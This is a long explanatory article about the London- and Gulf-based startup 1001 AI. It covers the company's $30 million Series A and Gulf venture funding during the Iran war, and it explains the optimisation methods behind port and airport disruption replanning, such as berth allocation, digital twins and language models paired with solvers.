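# 1001's $30 million Series A and sovereign AI for Gulf infrastructure

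## The funding round and the market it was raised in

1001, also known as 1001 AI, is a startup based in London and the Gulf. It builds software for organisations that run airports, ports, energy sites and other critical infrastructure. The software collects data from an organisation's existing systems, keeps a continuously updated model of the operation, and recommends or carries out decisions, such as which berth a late ship should take. Bilal Abu-Ghazaleh founded the company in 2025 and is its chief executive. The company announced a $30 million funding round on 30 June 2026. Lux Capital, an American venture capital firm, led the round, and Saudi Arabia's Sanabil Investments took part. 1001 calls its product sovereign AI, which roughly means AI that stays under the control of the country or organisation using it.

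1001's first market is the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a bloc of six states: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. Researchers at the Baker Institute (2026), a policy institute at Rice University in Texas, describe the six as major players in developing and applying AI, outside the better-known contest between the United States and China. Abu-Ghazaleh sees a narrower opening in applied AI, meaning AI built into real operations. He told Semafor that the Middle East would not necessarily compete in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

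Startups like 1001 fund their early years by selling shares to investors in rounds. The first, called a seed round, usually pays for a small team and a first version of the product. A Series A is usually the first large sale of shares after that, and it pays for hiring and selling. One investor, or sometimes a small group, leads each round. The lead negotiates the price and terms with the founder, normally buys the most new shares, and does most of the checking of the company's accounts and claims. The other investors join on the same terms, so they rely partly on the lead's judgment.

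### The seed round of October 2025

Before 1001, Abu-Ghazaleh was a director at Scale AI, a Silicon Valley company that prepares data for training AI models. *Gulf megaprojects meet AI* (Wendel, 2025) described 1001 as "barely two months old" when it announced $9 million of seed money on 20 October 2025. The company therefore started in about August.

The American venture firms CIV, General Catalyst and Lux Capital co-led the seed round. The press release, which the regional startup platform Wamda reproduced in *1001 AI closes $9 million seed round to accelerate GCC landing* (2025), also names several angel investors, including Chris Ré, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit. Three others have ties to Gulf business: Amira Sajwani of the Dubai property developer DAMAC, Khalid Bin Bader Al Saud of RAED Ventures and Hisham Al-Falih of Lean Technologies.

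The company said it would spend the money on early deployments in the Gulf and on its teams in London and Dubai. It promised to launch its first customer deployment by the end of 2025.

### The Series A and its investors

Eight months later Lux led the Series A as well, this time alone. The second press release, in Wamda's *1001 closes $30 million Series A to build sovereign AI in GCC* (2026), lists three new funds (Sanabil Investments, Hanabi and 9Yards) and three returning backers (General Catalyst, CIV and Ré). New angel investors include Karim Atiyeh of the payments company Ramp, Kareem Amin of the sales software company Clay, and Russell Kaplan of Cognition, which makes AI coding agents.

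Lux favours defence and hard science. In January 2026 it raised $1.5 billion for its ninth fund, the largest in its history of more than 20 years, according to Bloomberg's *Lux Capital Raises $1.5 billion for Its Largest Ever Fund* (2026). It was among the first investors in the weapons maker Anduril and in Saildrone, which builds robotic boats. Sanabil belongs to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and the newsletter Middle East AI News' *1001 raises $30 million to build sovereign AI for the GCC* places 1001 on a growing list of AI companies that Sanabil has backed. UAE Preferred, a site on business between the UAE and the United States, identifies General Catalyst, CIV, 9Yards Capital and Hanabi Capital as American. Sanabil is therefore the only one of the six named funds that is not American. 1001 has not said how much each fund invested, so the Saudi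 state's share of the round could be large or token.

The published lists of investors differ a little. Latham & Watkins, the law firm that acted for 1001, names only Lux and the three returning backers in its notice, *Latham Advises 1001 AI on US$30 Million Series A* (2026), while Semafor names Lux and the three new funds. Neither list contradicts the company's longer one, and 1001 named all six funds again in job adverts a month later.

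The company plans to use the money to enlarge its team, especially in engineering, and to build up sales in the main GCC markets. According to Latham & Watkins, it also plans to add operations and deployment staff. Since the round, it has advertised for a *Deployment Lead* (2026) in Dubai and a *Head of Forward Deployed Engineering* (2026) in Doha, both on 31 July 2026, and for a *Machine Learning Engineer* (2026) in Doha or London on 27 August. A forward-deployed engineer works in the customer's offices, learns how the staff do their jobs, and writes software there. Every new customer needs a team on site at first, which helps explain why such a young company wants $30 million. Abu-Ghazaleh told Semafor that he plans to develop products with Gulf companies and then sell them abroad, possibly starting within 12 months.

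### Valuation, revenue and customers

Abu-Ghazaleh declined to tell Semafor the valuation, so outsiders can't work out how much of the company the investors bought. If they paid $30 million for a fifth of 1001, the deal valued the whole company at $150 million; if they got a tenth, it was $300 million. The lower valuation would suggest an ordinary bet on a young company, and the higher one considerable enthusiasm.

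The Series A release includes no revenue figures or customer names. A profile by the financial database Preqin describes a business model of subscriptions and partnerships, with products marketed in North America, Europe and Asia. The profile cites no source, and its description is hard to reconcile with Abu-Ghazaleh's statement that expansion beyond the Gulf is still to come.

Public sources do not settle whether 1001 has paying customers. Semafor wrote at the time of the round that the company "plans to work with" the Gulf's airlines, port operators and shipping companies, which suggests that the work had not yet begun. The July advert for a deployment lead is better evidence, because it says the new employee will work on site with customers "including airlines, airports, ports, and government operators". But an advert describes a job as the employer hopes it will be, and this one calls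 the successful applicant an early member of the deployment function. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *How AI Supports Real-Time Decision-Making in Saudi Arabia's Airports and Ports*, an interview from July 2026, Abu-Ghazaleh discussed delivery times and financial returns as if from experience, again without naming a client. Infrastructure operators often forbid suppliers to name them, so the lack of names does not prove that 1001 has no customers, but it does prevent outsiders from asking a customer whether the software works.

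### From an "operating system" to sovereign AI

Both press releases describe software that connects to a customer's existing systems, models the work, predicts trouble and automates decisions, but the later one gives a different reason for buying it.

| | October 2025 release | June 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Round | $9 million seed | $30 million Series A |
| Lead investors | CIV, General Catalyst, Lux Capital | Lux Capital |
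| Product | "AI-native operating system" | "sovereign AI for critical infrastructure" |
| Sectors | Aviation, logistics, construction, oil and gas | Aviation, ports and logistics, energy, industrials and manufacturing |
| Main benefit | Less waste and delay | Better decisions, under local ownership and control |
| First deployment | By the end of 2025, in construction | No date or project given |

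In its October release, the company focused on efficiency. It estimated that Gulf industries lose more than $10 billion a year to the kind of waste it hoped to reduce, and it did not use the word "sovereign". In its June release, the company put control first, saying its systems are "built, owned and governed locally" so that nobody can switch off a customer's infrastructure from outside. Deena Shakir, a partner at Lux, supplied a quotation for each release. In October Shakir talked about turning flights around, moving cargo and running construction sites. In June Shakir talked about frontier AI that Gulf countries could own and govern instead of importing it.

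The change came well before the Series A. Toolradar's *1001 AI*, an entry in a software directory, already describes the company as "The Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Platform" in a copy from 28 February 2026. The Iran war broke out that same day, so it cannot have prompted the new wording, though the wording suited the months that followed. General Catalyst's investor profile, *1001 AI*, still describes a platform for complex systems "like construction, ports and energy grids" in a copy from December 2025 and does not mention sovereignty, which would place the change in the winter. That is less certain, because investors do not always keep such profiles up to date, and this one gives the company's location as San Francisco.

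1001 has not publicly explained the change. One likely reason is that "sovereign" had become a useful word for raising money in the Gulf. In June 2026 CNTXT AI, a UAE company that promises customers full control over their data, announced a $60 million Series A, twice the size of 1001's, and said it would use the money to deploy sovereign AI infrastructure (Wamda, 2026). Sanabil's spokesperson also praised 1001 as a possible "key sovereign AI partner" for the region's institutions. Another possibility is that operators asked for local control once talks became serious. The public record does not show which explanation is right. In its July 2026 job adverts for engineers in Dubai and Doha, 1001 left out the word "sovereign" and said it builds "AI-powered operational intelligence", a phrase close to the one in General Catalyst's old profile. The engineering work therefore seems to have changed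 less than the way 1001 publicly describes itself.

The company may have dropped its plans for construction, which was to be its first sector. When Wendel interviewed Abu-Ghazaleh in November 2025, reallocating construction crews was still one of two examples of what the software would do, along with rerouting fuel trucks at an airport. By June 2026, construction was no longer on the company's list of sectors. However, the list is introduced by "including", so the omission may not mean that the plans were dropped.

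No public evidence shows that the deployment promised for the end of 2025 took place. The company does not mention it in the Series A release, although a completed first project would have been an obvious thing to advertise, and Abu-Ghazaleh did not mention it in the interviews with Semafor and Asharq Al-Awsat. Toolradar's entry from the end of February lists six employees and no products. The company had not claimed the entry, and headcounts in such directories are often rough, but a team anywhere near that size would have had trouble running a live system on a large building site. The schedule was also tight. Abu-Ghazaleh now says a customer's first application takes about 16 weeks, so a project ending on 31 December would have had to start in early September, some weeks before the company announced its seed money. 1001 may have begun a deployment in 2025 and kept it confidential or dropped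 it, or it may have begun one later in another sector.

### How large the round was

A $30 million round is large for the Middle East and North Africa (MENA). The main source of figures for the region is MAGNiTT, a data company in Dubai. In *MENA Venture Capital* (2026), its review of the first half of 2026, MAGNiTT counted $1.35 billion across 214 deals. The median deal was $2.0 million and the average $7.9 million, so 1001 raised fifteen times the median. The ten largest deals took 58% of the total, or about $783 million. Arab News (2026) lists the three biggest in the UAE as $250 million for the logistics company CargoX, $230 million for the fintech company Mal and $60 million for CNTXT AI. If those three are among the ten, the other seven averaged about $35 million, which would put a round of 1001's size near the bottom of the top ten.

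A $30 million Series A attracts less notice outside the region. In July 2026 Arrakis, a seven-month-old startup in London and Paris, announced a round of the same size for an AI "operating system" for aerospace, energy, logistics and manufacturing companies, as Kahn (2026) reported for *Fortune*. Arrakis works on a similar idea and was a little younger than 1001, but it had a different lead investor and no Gulf fund among its named investors. This suggests that $30 million was close to the going rate for industrial AI that year, and that investors did not pay a premium for the Gulf or for sovereignty. A single comparison cannot establish a market price, however, and a proper estimate would require both companies' valuations. Startups worldwide raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Crunchbase figures cited by Arab News, and MENA's total was under 0.3% of that.

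The region's Series A funding alone is a closer comparison. MAGNiTT put this at $215 million for March to July 2026 in *Five Months On* (2026), a study of the market before and after the outbreak of war. The $30 million that 1001 raised equals 14% of that. The study does not list individual deals, so it is unclear whether the total includes 1001's round. If it does not, adding the round brings the total to $245 million and 1001's share to 12%.

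MAGNiTT's earlier figures, for the first half of the year, may have left out 1001's round. Middle East AI News (2026), summarizing MAGNiTT's separate review of AI companies, gives total AI funding of $678 million for the half-year, with 82% of it, about $556 million, in deals of $20 million or more. CargoX, Mal and CNTXT AI raised $540 million between them. If MAGNiTT classes all three as AI companies, as the large shares for fintech and logistics in the same review suggest, only about $16 million remains, too little to include 1001's $30 million. This is weak evidence, because the percentages are rounded and the classification is a guess. MAGNiTT may also have added the round afterwards, in time for the five-month study. It does revise its numbers. SceneNow's *MENA Startup Funding Reaches $799M in Q1 2026* (2026) reported MAGNiTT's first figure for the opening quarter, which MAGNiTT later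 lowered to $679 million.

The case is clearer with Wamda, which publishes its own monthly counts. *MENA startup investment falls to $148.2 million in June 2026* (2026) reports $148.2 million across 41 startups. Four sectors account for $141.7 million of this: enterprise AI, fintech, regtech (software for complying with regulations) and proptech (property technology). Only $6.5 million is left for all other sectors, so 1001's $30 million would have to be in one of the four, most naturally enterprise AI. Wamda counted two startups in that sector, which raised $76 million together. CNTXT AI's $60 million leaves at most $16 million for the other startup.

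Wamda's half-year report, *MENA startups raise $1.7 billion in H1 2026 despite regional uncertainty* (2026), suggests the same thing. It puts enterprise AI funding at $67 million in two deals for the second quarter. That equals CNTXT AI's $60 million plus the $7 million reported the same month in SceneNow's *UAE's Algebra AI Emerges With $7 Million in Funding* (2026). Wamda's total for June is higher than its total for the whole quarter, so at least one is wrong, but 1001's round does not fit into either.

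Wamda did not count the round in July either, although the announcement came on the last day of June. Wamda's *MENA startups raise $173 million in July 2026* (2026) ranks e-commerce first and government technology second, the latter because of one $15 million round. A $30 million enterprise AI deal would have taken second place. The company's London base does not explain the omission, because Wamda labels 1001 a UAE company in its news listings. The omission looks like an oversight. Adding the round brings June's total to $178.2 million and makes 1001's share about 17%.

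### The Iran war and the "zero impact" statement

1001 announced its Series A four months after the Iran war began on 28 February 2026. The war brought attacks on Gulf states and disrupted shipping and aviation, 1001's intended markets, but Abu-Ghazaleh told Semafor that the war had "zero impact" on the company's fundraising discussions.

At first glance, the regional figures seem favorable for an AI startup raising a Series A in the spring of 2026. MAGNiTT found that total funding from March to July 2026 fell 27% from the previous five months, to $881 million, and the number of deals fell 34%. Pre-seed and seed funding, which goes to the youngest companies, fell 72% to $130 million. Series A funding held up best, falling only 4%. AI companies took half of all MENA venture funding in the first half of 2026, up from 22% a year earlier.

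The 4% figure needs care, however, because CNTXT AI's round alone equals 28% of the $215 million. If MAGNiTT counted it as a Series A, as the company itself called it, the remaining deals come to $155 million, roughly 31% below the total for the previous five months. That comparison is a little unfair, since the earlier period may also have had an outsized round, but it shows how few deals the stability depends on. AI funding was also spread across fewer deals, as their number fell by 56%, from 121 to 53, while the total raised grew.

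These totals lag investors' decisions, because venture deals typically take six to nine months from decision to close, according to MAGNiTT, cited in Semafor's *Middle East venture capital collapses as international investors retreat* (2026). On that schedule, investors who decided on the day the war began would not have closed before the end of August, so most of the Series A money that arrived between March and July must reflect decisions made before the war. Seed deals are smaller and generally quicker, which may be why they fell first. Philip Bahoshy, MAGNiTT's chief executive, made much the same point to Arab News and compared the year with 2020, when the market was stable in the first half and adjusted in the third quarter.

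On the usual schedule, 1001's investors would have made their decision between the end of September and the end of December 2025, a period that includes the seed announcement. If Lux decided on a second investment that winter, "zero impact" may be accurate but uninformative, because the war came too late to change the decision. But the round may have moved much faster than usual. Lux, General Catalyst, CIV and Ré already owned shares and knew the company, and Lux had raised its new fund seven weeks before the war. A round negotiated entirely in April and May would be much better evidence for Abu-Ghazaleh's statement. 1001 has not said when talks began or when the parties signed.

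The investors' nationality is a point in the founder's favour. Foreign investors pulled back sharply from the region in 2026. Their number fell from 181 in the first half of 2025 to 95 a year later, by MAGNiTT's count, and their share of the capital fell to 19%, from 48% in 2025. Regional investors supplied the other 81%, or $940 million, which implies about $220 million came from abroad. A $30 million round with five American funds is unusual in that market. Two of the five, Hanabi and 9Yards, were new to the company. They had no earlier investment to protect, so their decision to invest during a war means more than the returning backers' decision. How much more depends on how much they invested, which 1001 has not disclosed.

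There is also a selection problem, because reporters interview founders who have closed a round, while those whose investors withdrew in March do not issue press releases. The fall in deal numbers implies that many founders lost investors, although MAGNiTT warns against blaming the war for every change after February and notes that the shortage of late-stage deals is older. Abu-Ghazaleh may well be right about 1001, but the statement should not be applied to the whole market. Bahoshy expected the decline to run into 2027 if the war did not soon end in a peace deal. Funding in the first months after the round was mixed. In July, debt made up 56% of the region's startup funding, which leaves about $76 million of equity investment by Wamda's count. Funding rebounded to $375 million in August, but Hancock (2026) reported that two-thirds of it went to one company, the mobility business Moove.

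The war could affect 1001's sales as well as its fundraising. Abu-Ghazaleh told Semafor that the conflict had pushed more firms to consider using AI to build new supply chains and cut costs, since the region wants to depend less on the Strait of Hormuz. This is plausible, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. Meanwhile, 1001's prospective customers have lost business. In November 2025, Wendel described Dubai International Airport as on course for a record 96 million passengers that year. By September 2026, traffic was down 31% and the number of airlines serving Dubai had dropped from roughly 90 to 56 (Rashid, 2026, *War knocked Dubai's airport traffic down 31%*). Fortune (2026) reported that the United States and Iran had just exchanged fire for the first time since late July, and that Europe's aviation regulator had extended its warning to airlines to avoid airspace over parts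 of the Gulf. These conditions give an airport more disruption to manage but less income to spend on software. 1001 has published no sales figures that would show which effect has been stronger.

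## How a live model of an operation turns data into decisions

1001's product centres on a continuously updated model of an organisation's assets, processes, rules and dependencies, which Abu-Ghazaleh calls a "living operational model". At a port, the assets include berths, cranes and storage yards. A rule might keep tankers away from a certain berth, and a dependency might link a ship's berth to the trucks that collect its containers.

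1001 has published no technical documentation, so its algorithms are unknown. API Evangelist, a website that catalogues companies' programming interfaces, listed no public interface or developer documentation for 1001 in October 2026. The only public accounts of how the product works are the company's press releases and the founder's interviews. Researchers have published methods for nearly every step that Abu-Ghazaleh describes, and their results suggest what such software can do. 1001 may use some of these methods or quite different ones.

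### From separate systems to a proposed plan

Abu-Ghazaleh told Asharq Al-Awsat that 1001's on-site engineers start by tracing how work and data actually move through the client's organisation, which can differ from the official diagrams. Together with the client's staff, they pick one problem to solve first, such as handling delayed ships.

The software then has to bring together the client's separate systems. A port might have one for transport, one for warehouses, one for finance and purchasing, and others for customs and maintenance, and none covers the whole operation. 1001's software "sits above" these systems, according to the June press release that Wamda reproduced, so the client keeps them. Besides copying their data into one place, the software must match each ship in the transport system to its containers in the warehouse system and to any of its cargo that customs officers are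 holding.

The engineers also map the client's assets, processes and rules, and the links between them. Much of the information they need isn't in any database. An experienced planner may know that one crane slows down in the heat, or that a certain shipping line always reports its arrivals too early. 1001 uses AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks) to collect this knowledge from staff and add it to the model of the operation. Abu-Ghazaleh has not explained whether the agents interview people, read their messages or study their past decisions. Each method has weaknesses. For example, people leave things out of interviews, and past decisions may reflect habit as much as knowledge.

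From then on, the software compares incoming data with the plan. If a ship reports a new arrival time, the software should identify everything that depended on the old one, including the berth, cranes, crews, yard, trucks and trains. It then computes a new plan for all of these together, which Abu-Ghazaleh says takes minutes, and presents it to the operator's staff, who make the final decision. The staff can see the data, logic and alternatives behind each recommendation.

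Abu-Ghazaleh contrasts this with ordinary automation, in which a program follows a fixed rule. The program can send an alert or give a late ship's slot to the next ship in line, but it doesn't adjust the rest of the plan.

### Dashboards, digital twins and planning software

Several older kinds of software do part of this job. A dashboard, for example, displays data from one or more systems, such as the number of ships at anchor, but staff have to work out how to respond. 1001's software is supposed to work out the response as well.

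A digital twin is a software copy of a physical thing or place, updated with live data. *Digital Twin AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the Port of Rotterdam has worked with IBM on a twin for testing scenarios. The twin covers 42 kilometres and combines data on ship traffic, infrastructure, weather and geography, according to *Maritime Port Supply Chain Resilience* (2025), a review of port research. Some engineers call a copy that only receives data a "digital shadow", and reserve "twin" for one that also sends something back, such as a command. In practice the terms overlap. *Digital Twin-Based Simulation for Predictive Decision-Making in Waterway Logistics* (2026) describes a twin for inland shipping that runs predictions on top of a digital shadow, while people still make the decisions. In its simulations, ships often needed more time overall than under a purely reactive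 approach, because the software rerouted them as a precaution, but they frequently took more efficient routes.

By these definitions, 1001's living operational model is a digital twin that also includes business rules and staff knowledge and is connected to a planner. The founder's term is useful mainly for marking a difference in emphasis. Many twins reproduce a place in physical detail, while 1001 says it models the decisions people make there.

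Ports also have planning software already. A container terminal usually relies on a terminal operating system, which tracks containers and helps staff plan the yard, allocate cranes and dispatch trucks. If 1001's product works as Abu-Ghazaleh describes, it would add a single plan for activities that different systems now handle separately.

Competitors are also moving in this direction. China Daily's *Qingdao Port pushes intelligence deployment* (2026) reports that the Chinese port uses a "Berth Planning Agent" that analyses ship schedules, tides and other limits, produces a berthing plan within seconds and sends instructions straight to port equipment and terminal systems. Planners there used to combine 132 variables by hand and revise each plan several times. China Daily is state-owned, but if its claims are roughly right, a large port was already using software for the central decision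 in Abu-Ghazaleh's example before 1001 raised its Series A.

### A late ship and two berths

The example of the late ship is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose Ship A was due at berth 1 at 06:00 and needs eight hours there. It would have left at 14:00, when Ship B was due to arrive and use the same berth for six hours. Instead, Ship A arrives at 12:00 and occupies berth 1 until 20:00. Berth 2 is free from 16:00.

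If B keeps its original berth, it waits six hours and leaves at 02:00. Moving to berth 2 cuts the wait to two hours, so B leaves at 22:00. But the containers that B is due to load already stand near berth 1, and trucks would have to haul them across the port. If hauling them costs more than the four extra hours of waiting, B should keep its berth.

To compare the two, the port needs a price for an hour of waiting. *Intelligent Traffic Organization for Sea Ports*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, cites an estimate that ship operators can lose as much as $4,000 an hour. At that rate, the four hours are worth $16,000. But the shipping company bears that cost, while the terminal may have to pay for the trucks. Before software can calculate the best plan, someone has to make a commercial decision about how much the terminal should spend to save its customer's time.

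The choice of berth also depends on the cranes. Suppose A's eight hours assume three cranes, or 24 crane-hours of work. If the port adds a fourth crane, perhaps one that would be idle until B berths, A needs only six hours and leaves at 18:00. B then waits four hours for berth 1, and moving it saves two hours instead of four. A planner who assigns berths before cranes could lose three hours by moving B and only then discover that adding a crane would have lost less time.

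The port also has more choices if it acts early. Before A ties up, the port could send A to berth 2 and leave berth 1 for B.

| Plan | A waits | B waits | Total wait, before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ships use berth 1 | 0 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| B moves to berth 2 | 0 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Both use berth 1, with a fourth crane on A | 0 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| A moves to berth 2 (only before it ties up) | 4 hours | 0 hours | 4 hours |

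Moving A is better than moving B only if moving A's containers instead of B's saves more than the equivalent of two hours. A rule that reassigns only the ship left without a berth would never move A, even when that is the better choice.

### The berth allocation problem

Researchers call this the berth allocation problem. Xu, Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Metaheuristics under Uncertainty for Berth Allocation and Quay Crane Assignment*, set out a standard version that includes cranes. For each ship i, the port knows the expected arrival time aᵢ, the length lᵢ and the amount of work pᵢ. It must choose:

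- the ship's position along the quay, xᵢ
- the time when work starts, sᵢ, and the time when it ends, dᵢ
- for each crane k and each period t, whether that crane works on that ship: yᵢₖₜ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not

The objective is to minimise the total time that ships spend in port, Σᵢ (dᵢ − aᵢ). The main constraints are:

- Work cannot start before the ship arrives: sᵢ ≥ aᵢ.
- Two ships cannot occupy the same stretch of quay at the same time. For every pair i and j, either one lies wholly to one side of the other (xᵢ + lᵢ ≤ xⱼ, or the reverse) or one leaves before the other starts (dᵢ ≤ sⱼ, or the reverse).
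- A crane can serve only one ship at a time: Σᵢ yᵢₖₜ ≤ 1.
- Each ship gets enough crane time. If one crane does μ units of work per period, then Σₖ Σₜ μyᵢₖₜ ≥ pᵢ.

Further constraints set the minimum and maximum number of cranes per ship, keep the cranes a safe distance apart and restrict ships to certain tides.

On a chart with time along one axis and the quay along the other, each ship is a rectangle, and the task is to pack the rectangles without overlaps. This is difficult because the rectangles change shape with the number of cranes each ship gets. Giving one ship more cranes shortens its stay, but it may leave fewer for another ship, which then stays longer.

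In the invented example, the objective totals 20 hours if B keeps its berth (eight for A and 12 for B) and 16 hours if B moves. A solver, a program that searches for the best values of the variables, would therefore always move B, no matter how far away its containers were. The objective doesn't include the cost of hauling them. A real system needs a fuller objective, and most of the work of writing one is finding out what the port's staff care about and how much.

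The problem grows quickly. A five-day plan for 25 ships and ten cranes, divided into hours, has 30,000 yes-or-no variables for the cranes alone. Abu-Ghazaleh's claim that the software weighs "thousands of variables" is therefore believable and ordinary for this field. Exact methods can prove how close a plan is to the best possible one, but they often take too long on large problems. Many researchers instead use metaheuristics, general search strategies that find good plans without such a proof. A genetic algorithm, for example, keeps a collection of candidate schedules, combines parts of the better ones and discards the worst. Metaheuristics were the largest group of methods, at 34%, in the studies of berth planning under uncertainty that Xu and colleagues collected from 2008 to May 2026.

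A schedule that looks excellent can still fail when a ship is late. One remedy is to test each candidate schedule against many possible arrival times and prefer those that work for most of them. Another is to leave spare time between ships. Both make the plan a little worse on days when everything runs on time. Xu and colleagues also found that many studies use private data from a single terminal, which makes their results hard to compare. Ranking 1001's software against a rival's would be hard for the same reason.

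### Tracing and simulating a disruption

Before a solver can repair a plan, the software has to identify what the disruption affects. It can do this with a dependency graph, which represents ships, berths, crews and bookings as points, with a link wherever one depends on another. Starting from A's new arrival time, a program follows the links to berth 1, then to B's starting time, then to B's cranes and crew, the trucks with appointments to collect its containers, and the train due to carry some of those containers. Everything outside this chain can keep its old plan, which leaves the solver a smaller problem.

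The graph shows what a delay could affect, but not by how much. A train that leaves the next morning, for example, may have enough slack to absorb a six-hour delay. To estimate the effect, the software can run a simulation, which plays the operation forward from its present state and counts the delays. The effect often doesn't grow steadily with the length of the disruption. In *Impact of the Ripple Effect on the Resilience of Multimodal Container Port*, a simulation of crane outages, the port's ability to cope fell most sharply after 24 or 48 hours, depending on how severe the outage was. Beyond 60 hours, longer outages made little difference. Extrapolating from the first few hours would have missed both the sharp drop and the levelling off.

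*Digital Twin-based Smart Manufacturing* (2025) describes a factory system that combines these pieces. The system monitors the production line and uses an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in the factory and their relations. When a machine fails, a solver redistributes its work among neighbouring or additional machines. A program then builds a simulation of the new arrangement and runs it about 400 times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating one day at a port would take 3.6 minutes. Software that had to give an answer within minutes could therefore test only a few plans on one computer. It would need a solver to find good candidates first, or many computers running simulations in parallel.

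### Replanning at a port in the UAE

A plan goes out of date as soon as new data arrive, so the software has to solve the problem repeatedly. *Real-time management of berth allocation with stochastic arrival and handling times* (Umang, Bierlaire and Erera, 2013) tested this approach with data from Saqr Port in the UAE emirate of Ras Al Khaimah. The study is old, but few others are as close to 1001's market.

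The program kept a plan for the next five days. Whenever a ship's expected arrival changed, or handling it took more or less time than planned, the program replanned every ship not already at berth. Engineers call this a rolling horizon because the five-day window moves forward with time.

The objective had three parts: the time ships spend in port, the cost of departing from the original plan, and, for fairness, a penalty for extra delay to ships that arrive on time. In the invented example, Ship B is punctual. With the penalty weight of one that the researchers chose, each hour B waits counts once as time in port and again as unfair delay. Moving B therefore saves the equivalent of eight hours instead of four, and the port could justify spending twice as much on hauling containers.

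The researchers simulated 100 sets of disruptions in each of four situations. They compared their optimiser with a simple program that imitated the port's existing practice of giving each arriving ship the free position that was cheapest for that ship alone. They also calculated the best possible plan given perfect knowledge of what would happen.

| Traffic and uncertainty | Cost above the perfect plan: existing practice | Cost above the perfect plan: optimiser | Average wait: existing practice | Average wait: optimiser |
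|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, low uncertainty | 17% | 3% | 1.7 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Quiet, high uncertainty | 25% | 4% | 3.0 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Busy, low uncertainty | 64% | 34% | 21.5 hours | 17.1 hours |
| Busy, high uncertainty | 67% | 56% | 24.6 hours | 23.0 hours |

These results, which leave out the cost of departing from the original plan, amount to savings over existing practice of about 12% and 17% in the quiet port, 19% in the busy port with low uncertainty, and 7% in the busy port with high uncertainty. Congestion alone did not make the optimiser less useful, since the busy port with low uncertainty gained the most, at more than four hours per ship. But when arrivals at the busy port could be ten hours early or late, new information soon made even a carefully optimised plan out of date. This last case may be the most relevant to 1001's customers, because the Iran war has disrupted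 shipping in the Gulf.

In both situations with high uncertainty, the optimiser also departed further from the original plan than existing practice did, which means more work for crews and trucks. When the researchers added a penalty for these changes, counting a 500-metre shift along the quay as one hour of delay, the optimiser was still the best method in 96% of runs for the quiet port with low uncertainty, but in only 28% for the busy port with high uncertainty. A simpler program, which placed one ship at a time but estimated the effect on all the others, stayed closer to the original plan and finished almost instantly, while the optimiser could take a few minutes.

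The researchers chose the 500-metre figure by intuition and trials because they had no data on the port's real costs. At that rate, it would be worth moving Ship B up to two kilometres to save four hours of waiting. A port with few trucks would presumably accept only a shorter move for the same saving. The data were also limited to little more than 20 ships over ten days, and the comparison was with a program that imitated the port's planners but didn't look as far ahead as experienced people do.

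### Recovery at airports

An airport has a similar problem with aircraft and gates. *A Benders and column generation method to the integrated airline schedule* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it helps to plan flights and gates together. Airlines usually decide which flights to delay or cancel and which aircraft to use before they look for gates, so they can only guess how many flights the gates can take.

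The ten test cases came from a public competition dataset. The smallest had 24 flights and four aircraft, and the largest had 464 flights, 81 aircraft and 35 airports. Each involved one or two disruptions of an hour or two, such as a hub closure. The method proposes a plan for the flights and aircraft, then checks whether the gates can handle it. If they can't, it adds a constraint that rules out the faulty plan and tries again. It builds only the aircraft routes that might improve the plan, instead of listing every possible route. On a laptop, it solved all ten cases in under five minutes, with costs within 2% of the theoretical minimum.

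Working in sequence was faster but depended on the guess. When the guess was too high, three of the ten plans could not be carried out, because aircraft would have landed with no gate to go to. In the largest case, the plan needed 233 gates, 27 more than the joint plan. In the other seven cases, the joint plan was only 1% to 6% cheaper. When the guess was too low, every plan worked, but the joint plan cost 11% to 80% less. In the largest case, the low guess led to 18 cancelled flights instead of nine and raised the cost from about $382,000 to $596,000.

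This supports Abu-Ghazaleh's argument that the hardest problems in airports and ports are coordination problems. But with a good guess of capacity, planning in sequence came close to the joint plan, so the benefit of joint planning depends on how accurately the departments now estimate each other's capacity. The researchers had to generate the gate counts because the dataset did not include them.

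The study also shows that decisions are still hard to compute once the data is connected. When the researchers gave the whole problem to CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, it could not finish in a reasonable time, and it ran out of memory on the large cases. They needed a special method to solve three parts of the operation together. Other recent studies solve even less of the operation at once. *Reactive Scheduling of Integrated Quayside Operations Under Uncertainty* (Wijesooriya, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2025) reschedules cranes after a late arrival or a breakdown but leaves the berths unchanged, and its method was tested only on small problems. *Scheduling truck arrivals for efficient container flow management in port logistics* (Baldouski, Krész and Dávid, 2025) treats the trucks separately and uses a rolling horizon where the full problem is too hard to solve.

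Abu-Ghazaleh says that 1001's software "sees the entire operation at once" and replans berths, cranes, yard, trucks and trains together within minutes. That is more than any of these studies attempts. The software could do this by accepting approximate answers, or by dividing the problem and passing results back and forth between the parts. But a customer should ask which decisions the software makes jointly and how far its plans are from the best possible ones.

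### Language models and solvers

Most of the methods described so far are older than the current wave of AI. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, add a way to get information into and out of them. Ports run partly on emails, radio calls and conversations, which a solver cannot use. A language model can turn a message such as "crane 4 is out until six" into a constraint that sets every variable for crane 4 to zero until 18:00. The solver then computes a new plan, and the language model can explain in ordinary words what changed and why.

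Research on this combination is growing. The review *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) cites an AI agent for berth allocation that draws on a knowledge graph, a kind of dependency graph with labelled links. It also cites ORLM, a framework for training language models to write optimisation problems. *PortAgent* (2025) applies a language model to vehicle dispatching at port terminals. 1001's agents, which collect knowledge from staff, probably do something similar, though the company has not confirmed that they use language models.

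This division of work is practical because a simple program can check a finished schedule against every constraint and confirm that no two ships overlap, whatever method produced it. Checking that the constraints themselves are right is much harder. Suppose a planner mentions that ships like B should not use berth 2 in a strong north-westerly wind, and the agent records only that they should not use berth 2. The solver will then keep B at berth 1 on calm days as well. Every plan it produces will pass the check, but B will wait four hours longer than necessary.

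If the agent misses the rule altogether, the mistake is easier to catch, because the software will sooner or later recommend berth 2 in a strong wind and an experienced planner will object. Rules that are too strict produce plans that look normal, so the staff have little reason to question them. An operator could look for such rules by using the software to identify which constraints add the most time and having the staff review those first.

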